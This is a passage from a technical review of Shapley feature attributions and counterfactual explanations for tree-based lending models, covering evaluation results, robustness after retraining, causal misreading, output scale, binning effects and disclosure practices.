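for those features. Here $u_i$ is the share of effort the user puts into feature $i$, which is either proportional to its credit or random, and $\lambda$ is the total effort. The user increases $\lambda$ until the decision changes. The explanation's "counterfactual-ability" is minus the cost of the change, measured in quantiles, or minus infinity if the decision never changes.

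For the loan applicant, a comparison with C alone would do badly on this measure. With $k=1$, the user would keep lowering debt and never be approved. If the comparison were with B, the user would instead increase years in the job and be approved soon after passing 5.

Albini and colleagues trained XGBoost models on home equity loans (HELOC, 23 features), Lending Club loans (20 features) and wine quality (11 features). They compared their method, Counterfactual SHAP, with ordinary SHAP using three other background sets: the whole training set, the training inputs with the opposite true label, and those with the opposite prediction. Ordinary SHAP did best with the opposite-prediction set. The table gives the percentage of rejected inputs for which Counterfactual SHAP did better than this version, minus the percentage for which it did worse.

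| Dataset | Neighbours | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 100 | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Lending Club | 100 | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Wine | 100 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |
| HELOC | 1 | −8.6 | −6.4 | −18.1 | −26.7 | −31.7 |
| Lending Club | 1 | −28.0 | −13.8 | −5.0 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Wine | 1 | −0.4 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.5 |

Albini and colleagues say that their method beats the rivals on all three datasets. With 100 neighbours, this is true if the user changes at least two features. But on both lending datasets the method loses at $k=1$, when the user changes only the feature with the largest credit. Most of the gains are modest. Without ties, a figure of 6.4 would mean that the method wins about 53% of comparisons and loses 47%.

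The results on the lending data are much worse with a single neighbour. Albini and colleagues suggest that too few counterfactuals describe the decision boundary poorly. This can happen because one reference can give the largest credit to a feature that has no effect on its own, as in the comparison with C.

### Does the test favour the method?

The test favours Counterfactual SHAP in two ways. First, the method picks references that are close in quantiles, and the test measures the size of a change in quantiles too. Albini and colleagues justify this measure as a common one in research on recourse, the study of how people can reverse a decision. They got similar results using the square root of the summed squares of the shifts, but this is still a distance in quantiles.

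Second, Counterfactual SHAP uses directions chosen for each input, while the other methods use one set of directions for all inputs, based on how each feature correlates with the outcome in the training data. In the second synthetic example, any such set would move one of the two inputs in the wrong direction. Albini and colleagues say they added these general directions to make the comparison fair, because ordinary SHAP provides none. However, they could have used the same formula to calculate directions for each input from the other methods' background sets. The results therefore don't show how much of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage comes from better credits and how much from better directions.

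Despite these advantages, the method sometimes loses, as the table shows. With 1,000 neighbours on the wine data, it lost by 37 points at $k=5$. That training set has only 3,428 wines, so the neighbours must include a large share of the wines with the opposite prediction, and the credits are probably similar to the rival's. The individual directions may therefore have caused much of the loss, since averages over distant references can point the wrong way, just as general directions can.

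The test also relies on an imagined user. Albini and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour is hard to predict and may vary greatly with context. They didn't test whether people who saw these explanations made better changes.

### When credits and counterfactuals agree

Credits measure changes in the score, but a counterfactual only needs to change the decision. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore calculates Shapley values for the decision instead of the score. For the loan applicant compared with C, this gives −0.5 for debt, −0.5 for years and 0 for income. Debt now ties with years, but lowering debt alone still does not change the decision.

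The paper's own example has six yes-or-no features. The model gives a positive decision if feature 1 is "yes" and either feature 2 is "yes" or features 3 and 4 both are. The explained input has "yes" for all six features, and the counterfactual changes the first five to "no". The credits for features 1 to 6 are 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12, 0 and 0. Here the largest credit does show what to change, because changing feature 1 alone reverses the decision. Feature 5's credit of 0 also shows that changing it was unnecessary, which a list of the changed features would not show.

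The 2023 paper proves that all changed features get equal credit if the counterfactual makes as few changes as possible. In that case, undoing any one of its $c$ changes restores the original decision, so each changed feature gets $1/c$ of the credit, just as income and debt each got half for the decision against A. For the loan applicant, changing only years gives such a counterfactual, so years gets all the credit. The credits then reliably show what to change, but they add no information to the list of changes.

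### Features a person cannot change

A counterfactual can correctly identify a change that would alter the model's output but still be useless to the person, who may be unable to make that change. In Luzio's example, one recommended change is to raise the average age of the applicant's accounts from 38 to 74 months. The applicant would have to have opened the accounts three years earlier.

Luzio tested how often this matters by marking features as fixed or as changeable in only one direction, then undoing any forbidden changes in the recommendations. On the HELOC data, the share of recommendations that led to approval fell from 98% to 37% for the NICE method, which changes 14% of the features, and from 97% to 55% for Luzio's own method, which changes 58%. When one change is impossible, a short recommendation has fewer others that could still lead to approval. Choosing references with feasible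 differences raised the share for Luzio's method from 55% to 65%.

This test disadvantages methods that were not given the forbidden changes. Khouna and colleagues show that an exact search can include such limits from the start, for example by fixing a person's age or allowing education only to increase. The search then finds the smallest permitted change, if one exists.

A model trained only for accuracy may leave some rejected people with no change they could realistically make to be approved. CERBO, a method by Hossain and colleagues, addresses this during training. A lender chooses an effort budget and the share of rejected people who should be able to gain approval within it. After adding each tree, the program assigns every training applicant a region of inputs that the applicant can reach within the budget, and adds up the lowest score each tree so far could give there. A positive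 total guarantees that moving into the region leads to approval. If too few rejected applicants have this guarantee, the program gives more weight to changes within the budget when it builds the next tree.

In simulated deployments, CERBO guaranteed achievable changes for at least 70% of rejected people in 11 of 12 settings, while an earlier method, RABIT, did so in 2. On bail data, CERBO raised the share of people with such changes from 64% to 77% while matching RABIT's accuracy.

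### Changes that bring others with them

The calculations so far change one feature while holding the others fixed, but this isn't always possible. In the loan tree, the debt ratio is debt as a percentage of income. The rejected applicant earns 30 and has a debt ratio of 50, so the debt is 15. If income rose to 60 and the debt stayed at 15, the ratio would fall to 25 and the score would rise to 0.9. The hybrid with an income of 60 and a debt ratio of 50 scores only 0.3, which wrongly suggests that a higher income would not be enough.

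A side effect can also undo a good recommendation. Suppose the applicant follows the counterfactual by staying in the job until the sixth year, but gets a raise to 42 before then. With the same debt of 15, the ratio is 35.7. The tree now sends the applicant to the debt test. The applicant narrowly fails it, and the lender rejects the application again.

A program could account for these effects if it were told how each change affects the other features. The link between income and the debt ratio is simple arithmetic, but the link between tenure and pay has to come from knowledge about the world. Lucic and colleagues note that such causal information is rarely available in practice. Albini and colleagues leave it to future work, so they assume in their test that users can change each feature independently.

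### Recommendations that fail after retraining

Lenders retrain their models, and a recommendation that worked for the old model may not work for the new one. The closest counterfactuals are especially likely to stop working because they lie just past a threshold. If the lender's next tree required more than 6 years in the job instead of more than 5, an applicant who had waited until just after the fifth year would be rejected.

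Dutta, Long and colleagues measured this for XGBoost models in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022). They removed a single training example from the German Credit data and retrained the model with the same settings. Only about 73% of the counterfactuals from FOCUS still worked, compared with 92.5% of those that used the nearest accepted training input.

They also made a larger change by training one model on each half of the HELOC training data. They then tested their own method, RobX, which replaces fragile counterfactuals with more stable ones. RobX scores 1,000 random points around a counterfactual and subtracts the standard deviation of these scores from their average. If the result is too low, RobX moves the counterfactual towards real inputs that pass this test. In the table, cost is the total change across features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1.

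| Original method | Cost | Still valid | Cost with RobX | Still valid with RobX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Tweaking (searches paths to favourable leaves) | 0.19 | 18.7% | 1.55 | 100% |
| FOCUS | 0.21 | 29.5% | 1.52 | 100% |
| nearest accepted training input | 0.96 | 35.1% | 1.61 | 100% |
| FACE (follows a chain of real inputs) | 2.86 | 89.4% | 2.30 | 100% |

Dutta and colleagues describe the increase in cost as slight, but for Feature Tweaking it is eightfold. To be safe from a change in the model, an applicant would have to do far more than the original model required.

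A simpler precaution is to aim for a higher score than the lender requires. When Dutta and colleagues raised FOCUS's target score from 0.5 to 0.7, 92.2% of its counterfactuals remained valid, and their average distance from the original inputs was only 0.59. But an outlier detector classified about half of these counterfactuals as unlike the real data, compared with about 5% of those from RobX.

No counterfactual remains valid under every possible change to the model. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any ensemble there is another that rejects all of the first one's counterfactuals from a given dataset. They argue that recommendations should survive small changes, such as retraining on similar data, but not necessarily large ones, such as a new model for a changed economy. A lender could instead promise to accept anyone who follows an earlier recommendation. Dutta and colleagues object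 that this would require storing every recommendation, and that two almost identical applicants could get different decisions because only one had received a promise.

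## How are these explanations misread?

People sometimes take a large credit as advice on what to change, a zero credit as proof that the tree ignores a feature, or an average credit as typical. They can just as easily mistake a credit for a cause of events in the world. They may also overlook that a credit's size depends on how the model scores people who could not exist, on the scale of the output, and on how each feature is recorded.

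### Reading credit as a cause

The comparison with B attributes the whole −0.5 to years in the job. The tree gives the applicant a lower score than B because the applicant has spent less time in the job. This doesn't show that being new in a job makes people default. For example, illness might make some people both change jobs and miss payments. Staying in a job longer would then raise their scores without making them more likely to repay.

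Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's credit, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They argue that none of these follows without strong assumptions about the process that produced the data. The first is the easiest to defend in a comparison with one reference, because switching a model's inputs does change its output. The second can be false even about the model. For example, raising the rejected applicant's income from 30 to 31 does not change the tree's output, however much credit income received.

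SHAP's documentation may add to the confusion, because it describes the interventional method as following "the rules dictated by causal inference". Here, those rules are about changing the values entered into the model, so following them doesn't make a feature's credit a measure of the effect of changing a person's circumstances.

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues argued that fixing the mathematical problems of Shapley values requires causal reasoning. One proposal they discuss allows only orders in which causes switch before their effects. In the loan tree, income helps determine the debt ratio, so income would have to switch first. Compared with A, income would then get −0.8 and debt 0, instead of −0.5 and −0.3. They consider it a significant limitation that the credits depend so much on what the analyst already knows about causes.

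Martin and Haufe (2026) make a more recent criticism in *cc-Shapley*. In their main example, a doctor tests patients for diabetes by measuring their blood glucose after breakfast. A patient's glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes, yet eating more carbohydrate gets a negative credit for diabetes. This is due to collider bias. Breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, so among patients with the same glucose, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes.

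Their argument concerns observational Shapley values, which fill in missing features by conditioning on the known ones. It isn't directly about credit against a reference input, but the same misreading is possible there. According to Martin and Haufe's formula, the probability of diabetes given glucose $G$ and carbohydrate $C$ is approximately

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.4\,(G-0.4C-109)}}$$

Two patients both have a glucose of 130, but one ate 85 units of carbohydrate and the other ate 35. The model gives them diabetes probabilities of about 0.5% and 94%, respectively. If the second patient is the reference, the explanation attributes the whole difference, −0.94, to carbohydrate. This correctly describes a good model, which should give less weight to a high glucose reading after a large breakfast, but it would be wrong to conclude that large breakfasts prevent diabetes.

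Martin and Haufe's remedy changes how the other features enter the calculation. Let $Y$ be 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others. For a feature $X_j$ and a set $S$ of other features, they measure

$$I_{\mathrm{do}(S)}(X_j)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_j,\mathrm{do}(S)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid \mathrm{do}(S)]$$

where $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means that someone sets the features in $S$ instead of observing them. Setting a patient's glucose artificially would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes. Knowing about breakfast would then say nothing about diabetes, so carbohydrate gets zero. In another simulated example, ordinary observational values gave a high body mass index a negative credit for diabetes, and the new values made it positive.

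The remedy requires a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which), which is often unavailable. It also requires two new models for every feature and every set of other features, and it assumes that no hidden causes link the variables. Because it trains new models, it explains the disease rather than the output of an existing model. A lender couldn't use it to explain to a rejected applicant how the lender's tree had reached its decision.

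Readers can quickly check for causal misreading by comparing a feature's credit with that feature's own association with the outcome. In the breakfast example, carbohydrate alone has no association with diabetes, so a large credit for it should make the reader suspicious. This check can raise false alarms, because some features matter only in combination. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives an example in which the risk of default depends on whether two yes-or-no features differ, and neither feature alone predicts default.

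The same paper distinguishes how much a feature contributes to a difference in scores from how much evidence it gives about default. Suppose applicants with otherwise identical records have a 10% chance of default, and learning about one applicant's use of revolving credit raises this estimate to 20%. The odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, and its natural logarithm, 0.81, measures how much evidence the information adds. A lender needs data on actual defaults to calculate this number, which still doesn't predict what would happen if the applicant paid off a balance.

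Defenders of Shapley credits can reply that some questions are about the model. Under Regulation B, the reasons for a credit denial must relate to factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that listed the true causes of default, but not the features behind the applicant's score, would violate this rule.

### Hybrids that could not exist

Suppose another lender scores applicants by age and years in the job. The rejected applicant is 22 with 1 year in the job, and the reference is 52 with 30 years. One hybrid of the two is a 22-year-old with 30 years in the job.

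The lender could use either of two trees. The first gives 0.9 to anyone with more than 20 years in the job. It gives everyone else 0.3 if they are 25 or younger and 0.7 if they are older. The second tree tests age first and gives 0.3 to everyone 25 or younger. It gives older applicants 0.9 if they have more than 20 years in the job and 0.7 otherwise.

| | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|
| score at age 52 with 30 years in the job | 0.9 | 0.9 |
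| score at age 52 with 1 year | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| score at age 22 with 30 years | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| score at age 22 with 1 year | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| credit for age | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| credit for years in the job | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The two trees give the same score to every person who could exist, so no test on real applicants could distinguish them. But most of the credit goes to years in the job in the first tree and to age in the second, only because the trees score one impossible person differently.

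Kumar and colleagues objected to the use of impossible inputs. In a single tree, every leaf comes from at least some training examples, but an impossible hybrid can reach a leaf that comes from people very different from it. For example, the first tree's score of 0.9 comes entirely from older workers. A leaf for people under 25 with more than 20 years in the job could exist only because of errors in the data. In an ensemble, a hybrid can also reach a combination of leaves, one in each tree, that no real person reaches.

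Impossible hybrids of the input and the reference matter only if the model combines the features. If an ensemble adds up trees that each test a single feature, switching a feature has the same effect whatever the hybrid's other values are, so the order of switching makes no difference.

A lender can test the problem by listing the hybrids, marking the impossible ones and recalculating the credits with other scores for them. If the impossible 22-year-old scores $h$, then

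$$\phi_{\text{age}}=\frac{h-1.3}{2},\qquad \phi_{\text{years}}=\frac{0.1-h}{2}$$

As $h$ rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the credit for age goes from −0.5 to −0.2 and the credit for years goes from −0.1 to −0.4. Their ranking reverses at $h = 0.7$. The lender can be confident that the two features together account for −0.6, but can't be confident which matters more.

Choosing a different reference can remove the problem. If the reference is a 45-year-old who has been in the job for 3 years, both hybrids are possible people. Another option is to switch linked features together, such as the balance, limit and utilisation of revolving credit in the earlier example. Readers then can't tell from the combined attribution whether the problem is a high balance or a low limit, and combinations with the remaining features may still be unrealistic. A third option is to fill in missing features by conditioning,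 which has the problems described earlier.

Defenders of hybrids reply that they are useful for finding out which features a model uses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the interventional method never gives credit to a feature that the model ignores. Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional TreeSHAP as the default for tabular data, with a discussion of conditioning where features are structurally linked. The guarantee about unused features is valuable in an audit, but it doesn't help with the two trees above, because both use both features and the dispute is about how much they use each one.

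### The scale of the output

The scores in the loan tree are probabilities of repayment. Many programs instead use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Higher probabilities have higher log-odds, so switching between the two scales never changes which of two applicants scores higher, but it can change which feature gets the most credit. Here are the hybrids from the comparison with C, on both scales.

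| Features taken from the explained applicant | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| none (this is C) | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| income | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| debt | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| years | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| income and debt | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| income and years | 0.1 | −2.20 |
| debt and years | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| all three (this is the explained applicant) | 0.1 | −2.20 |

The Shapley formula for income is the same as before, with log-odds in place of probabilities:

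$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13(0.41-2.20)+\tfrac16(0.41+0.85)+\tfrac16(-2.20-2.20)+\tfrac13(-2.20+0.85)=-1.57$$

The same calculation for the other features gives the second row below.

| Scale | Income | Debt | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.80 |
| log-odds | −1.57 | −1.52 | −1.30 | −4.39 |

Debt ranks first in probability, but income ranks first in log-odds, because log-odds stretch differences near 0 and 1. Switching income raises the score from 0.3 to 0.6 in one hybrid and lowers it from 0.3 to 0.1 in another. The rise is larger than the fall in probability (0.3 compared with 0.2) but smaller in log-odds (1.25 compared with 1.35).

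A credit can even change sign between probability and log-odds. Against the reference with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 50 and 8 years in the job, income's credit is the average of these two effects, which is +0.05 in probability and −0.05 in log-odds. The rankings against A and B are the same on both scales.

By default, SHAP explains the raw output of the trees, which is log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM classifiers and probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. Two lenders whose models match on every applicant's probability could therefore report different main reasons for the same rejection just because they use different software.

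Users also make mistakes when they convert individual credits from log-odds to probabilities. For example, converting income's credit of −1.57 gives 0.17, which isn't the probability of any outcome. Users can convert the total log-odds instead. C's log-odds of 2.20 plus the credits of −4.39 give −2.20 after rounding, which is a probability of 0.1.

Using several references also changes the starting point. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that averaging log-odds differs from averaging probabilities. The average probability for A, B and C is 0.80, but their average log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.83.

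There is a good technical reason to use log-odds for boosted trees, because the ensemble adds up its trees on this scale. Log-odds also suit some other models, such as weighted naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a separate term for each feature. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that the Shapley values for these classifiers equal those terms apart from a fixed shift. But a lender who sets interest rates by the chance of default is likely to care more about probabilities. The simplest safeguard is to calculate the credits on both scales and avoid naming a single main reason if the two scales give different ones.

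### How the data record a feature

Binning replaces exact values with ranges. Suppose a program replaces every number of years in the job from 0 to 10 with the midpoint, 5, before explaining the rejection. C's 8 years and the rejected applicant's 2 years both become 5. The credits for income, debt and years change from −0.25, −0.30 and −0.25 to −0.50, −0.30 and 0, but checking only the scores would not reveal this, because the tree still gives C 0.9 and the rejected applicant 0.1.

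Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested the effect of grouping ages into ranges, using US census data about 46,144 people in Virginia. They trained XGBoost models with different numbers of age ranges to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Age got more credit when there were more ranges. For some people, age's rank differed by as many as 20 places from its rank in a model that used exact ages. The data had only eight features, so the rankings must have counted the yes-or-no columns of each category separately.

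They also recoded race in the data as one group versus everyone else, and race's average credit fell whichever group they singled out.

These experiments retrained the model each time, so part of the change is real. A model that sees only broad age ranges has less information about age and may rely on it less. In a separate example, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and sorted one person's age into 12 ranges. The size of age's credit fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank from first to fifth.

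*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) studies a fixed model more systematically. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on older census data and explained its predictions for 120 people. Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of one of 3, 5 or 10 ranges, which had either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. Because the explanation method estimates Shapley values by sampling, Patel also repeated the explanations with unchanged ages to measure the random variation.

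In all six versions, the median change in age's credit was larger than this variation, by factors of 2.4 to 59. A change counted as large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between repeated runs, which were tiny. By that standard, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in age's credit without any change in their predicted class. The median change was about 0.02 in probability with three ranges of equal width. With ten ranges of equal size, it was only 0.0009, which few readers would care about.

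The rankings hardly changed. In the median case, the same three features ranked highest in every version. This differs from the large shifts in the 2025 experiments, perhaps because Patel didn't retrain the model and counted each category as one feature. In a smaller test, age's credit changed about twice as much with a retrained model as with the fixed model.

Patel also proves that binning is equivalent to changing the inputs. If $q$ is the binning step, $f$ the model, $x$ the explained input and $D$ the background set, then

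$$\phi(f\circ q,\;x,\;D)=\phi\bigl(f,\;q(x),\;q(D)\bigr)$$

Each value in a hybrid comes from either the explained input or a reference, so binning the hybrid gives the same result as binning the two inputs and then combining them. Shapley values can therefore be defended as correct explanations of the binned inputs that are misread as explanations of the original ones. An analyst can avoid this misreading by explaining the features as the deployed model receives them, and can test how much the result depends on the chosen ranges by repeating the calculation with other reasonable ones.

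Splitting a category into columns can also make an explanation count the same fact twice. Hwang and colleagues describe a non-smoker whose low risk of lung cancer is credited to not smoking twice, once because "smoker: no" is true and once because "smoker: yes" is false. They add up the credits for such columns. Switching the columns together, as described earlier for housing status, also avoids the duplication.

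### What people do with the credits

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested how people use Shapley credits when reviewing risky cases, such as possible fraud. The 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. In each review, they saw the model's score with either no explanation or one of eight kinds of Shapley credits, then made a decision and rated their confidence. They also rated the clarity of any explanation they saw.

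The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means better odds of a correct decision or a higher confidence rating than without an explanation. For clarity, the baseline is the average explanation.

| How the method fills in missing features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero for every feature | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| the mean of every feature | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
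| values drawn evenly from each feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| values from real cases | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| each value from a different real case | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| conditioning on known features | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| generated counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| real cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No method reliably improved accuracy, but several made people more confident, especially conditioning, counterfactuals and the mean. The study describes this as a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. There is good evidence that these methods raised confidence, but the study didn't directly show that the explanations made people follow wrong scores more often.

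The study used a fast neural network to approximate the credits. For counterfactuals, the network's top-ranked feature matched that of a slower, more accurate method only 53% of the time. Participants probably saw these approximations. If so, they became more confident after seeing credits in which the wrong feature often ranked highest.

The last row of the table shows that participants found credits less clear than average when the references had a chosen output, such as approved applicants. This is surprising, because such references should suit people's preference for contrastive explanations. The study was blinded and used the same interface for every method, so participants probably didn't know what each case was being compared with, which would make the comparison hard to follow. The study's only fixed references were zeros and means, so it also didn't test a comparison with one particular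 person.

Kumar and colleagues summarise earlier studies with similar findings. In one, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represented but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. In another, managers decided a model was useful because its most important features matched their intuitions. A third found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

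### What to disclose

A selectively chosen set of reference inputs can make a feature's role look smaller than it is, so readers need to know which references the analyst used and why. Sarpong and Commey consider it correct for an explanation to depend on its reference. They call this dependence a failure only when researchers leave the reference unstated, or present the credit given to each feature as the only possible result.

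A proposed checklist for studies that use such credits has ten items, though it is not an agreed standard. It covers the model and its output, the definition of the features, the reference, the treatment of missing features, and the method of calculation. Studies would also report the method's mathematical guarantees, two kinds of tests, known problems, and whether the credits were altered for display, for example by removing their signs.

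For the comparison with C, the lender could disclose the following.

| What to disclose | Entry for the rejected applicant |
|---|---|
| model and output | the loan tree's score, which is 0.1 for the applicant and 0.9 for C |
| scale | probability; in log-odds, income ranks above debt |
| features | income, debt ratio and years in the job, exactly as the tree receives them |
| reference | one approved applicant with an income of 60, a debt ratio of 20 and 8 years in the job, and the reason for choosing this person |
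| missing features | take C's values, whatever the other features are |
| calculation | exact, with no sampling |
| credits | income −0.25, debt −0.30, years −0.25 |
| known problems | the debt ratio depends on income; other approved applicants give different credits |

In Sarpong and Commey's checklist, the entry on calculation needs care when there are many references. Their example uses a credit-risk model and 1,000 references from the training data. They state that there is no sampling error, although another sample of references would give slightly different credits. A complete disclosure would also include how the analyst drew the sample and how much the credits vary between references.

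The full list is mainly useful to auditors and other analysts. A rejected applicant could get a shorter version: "We compared you with an approved applicant who had a higher income, less debt and more years in the job. Each difference lowered your score by a similar amount. If we had compared you with a different approved applicant, the reasons could have been different."
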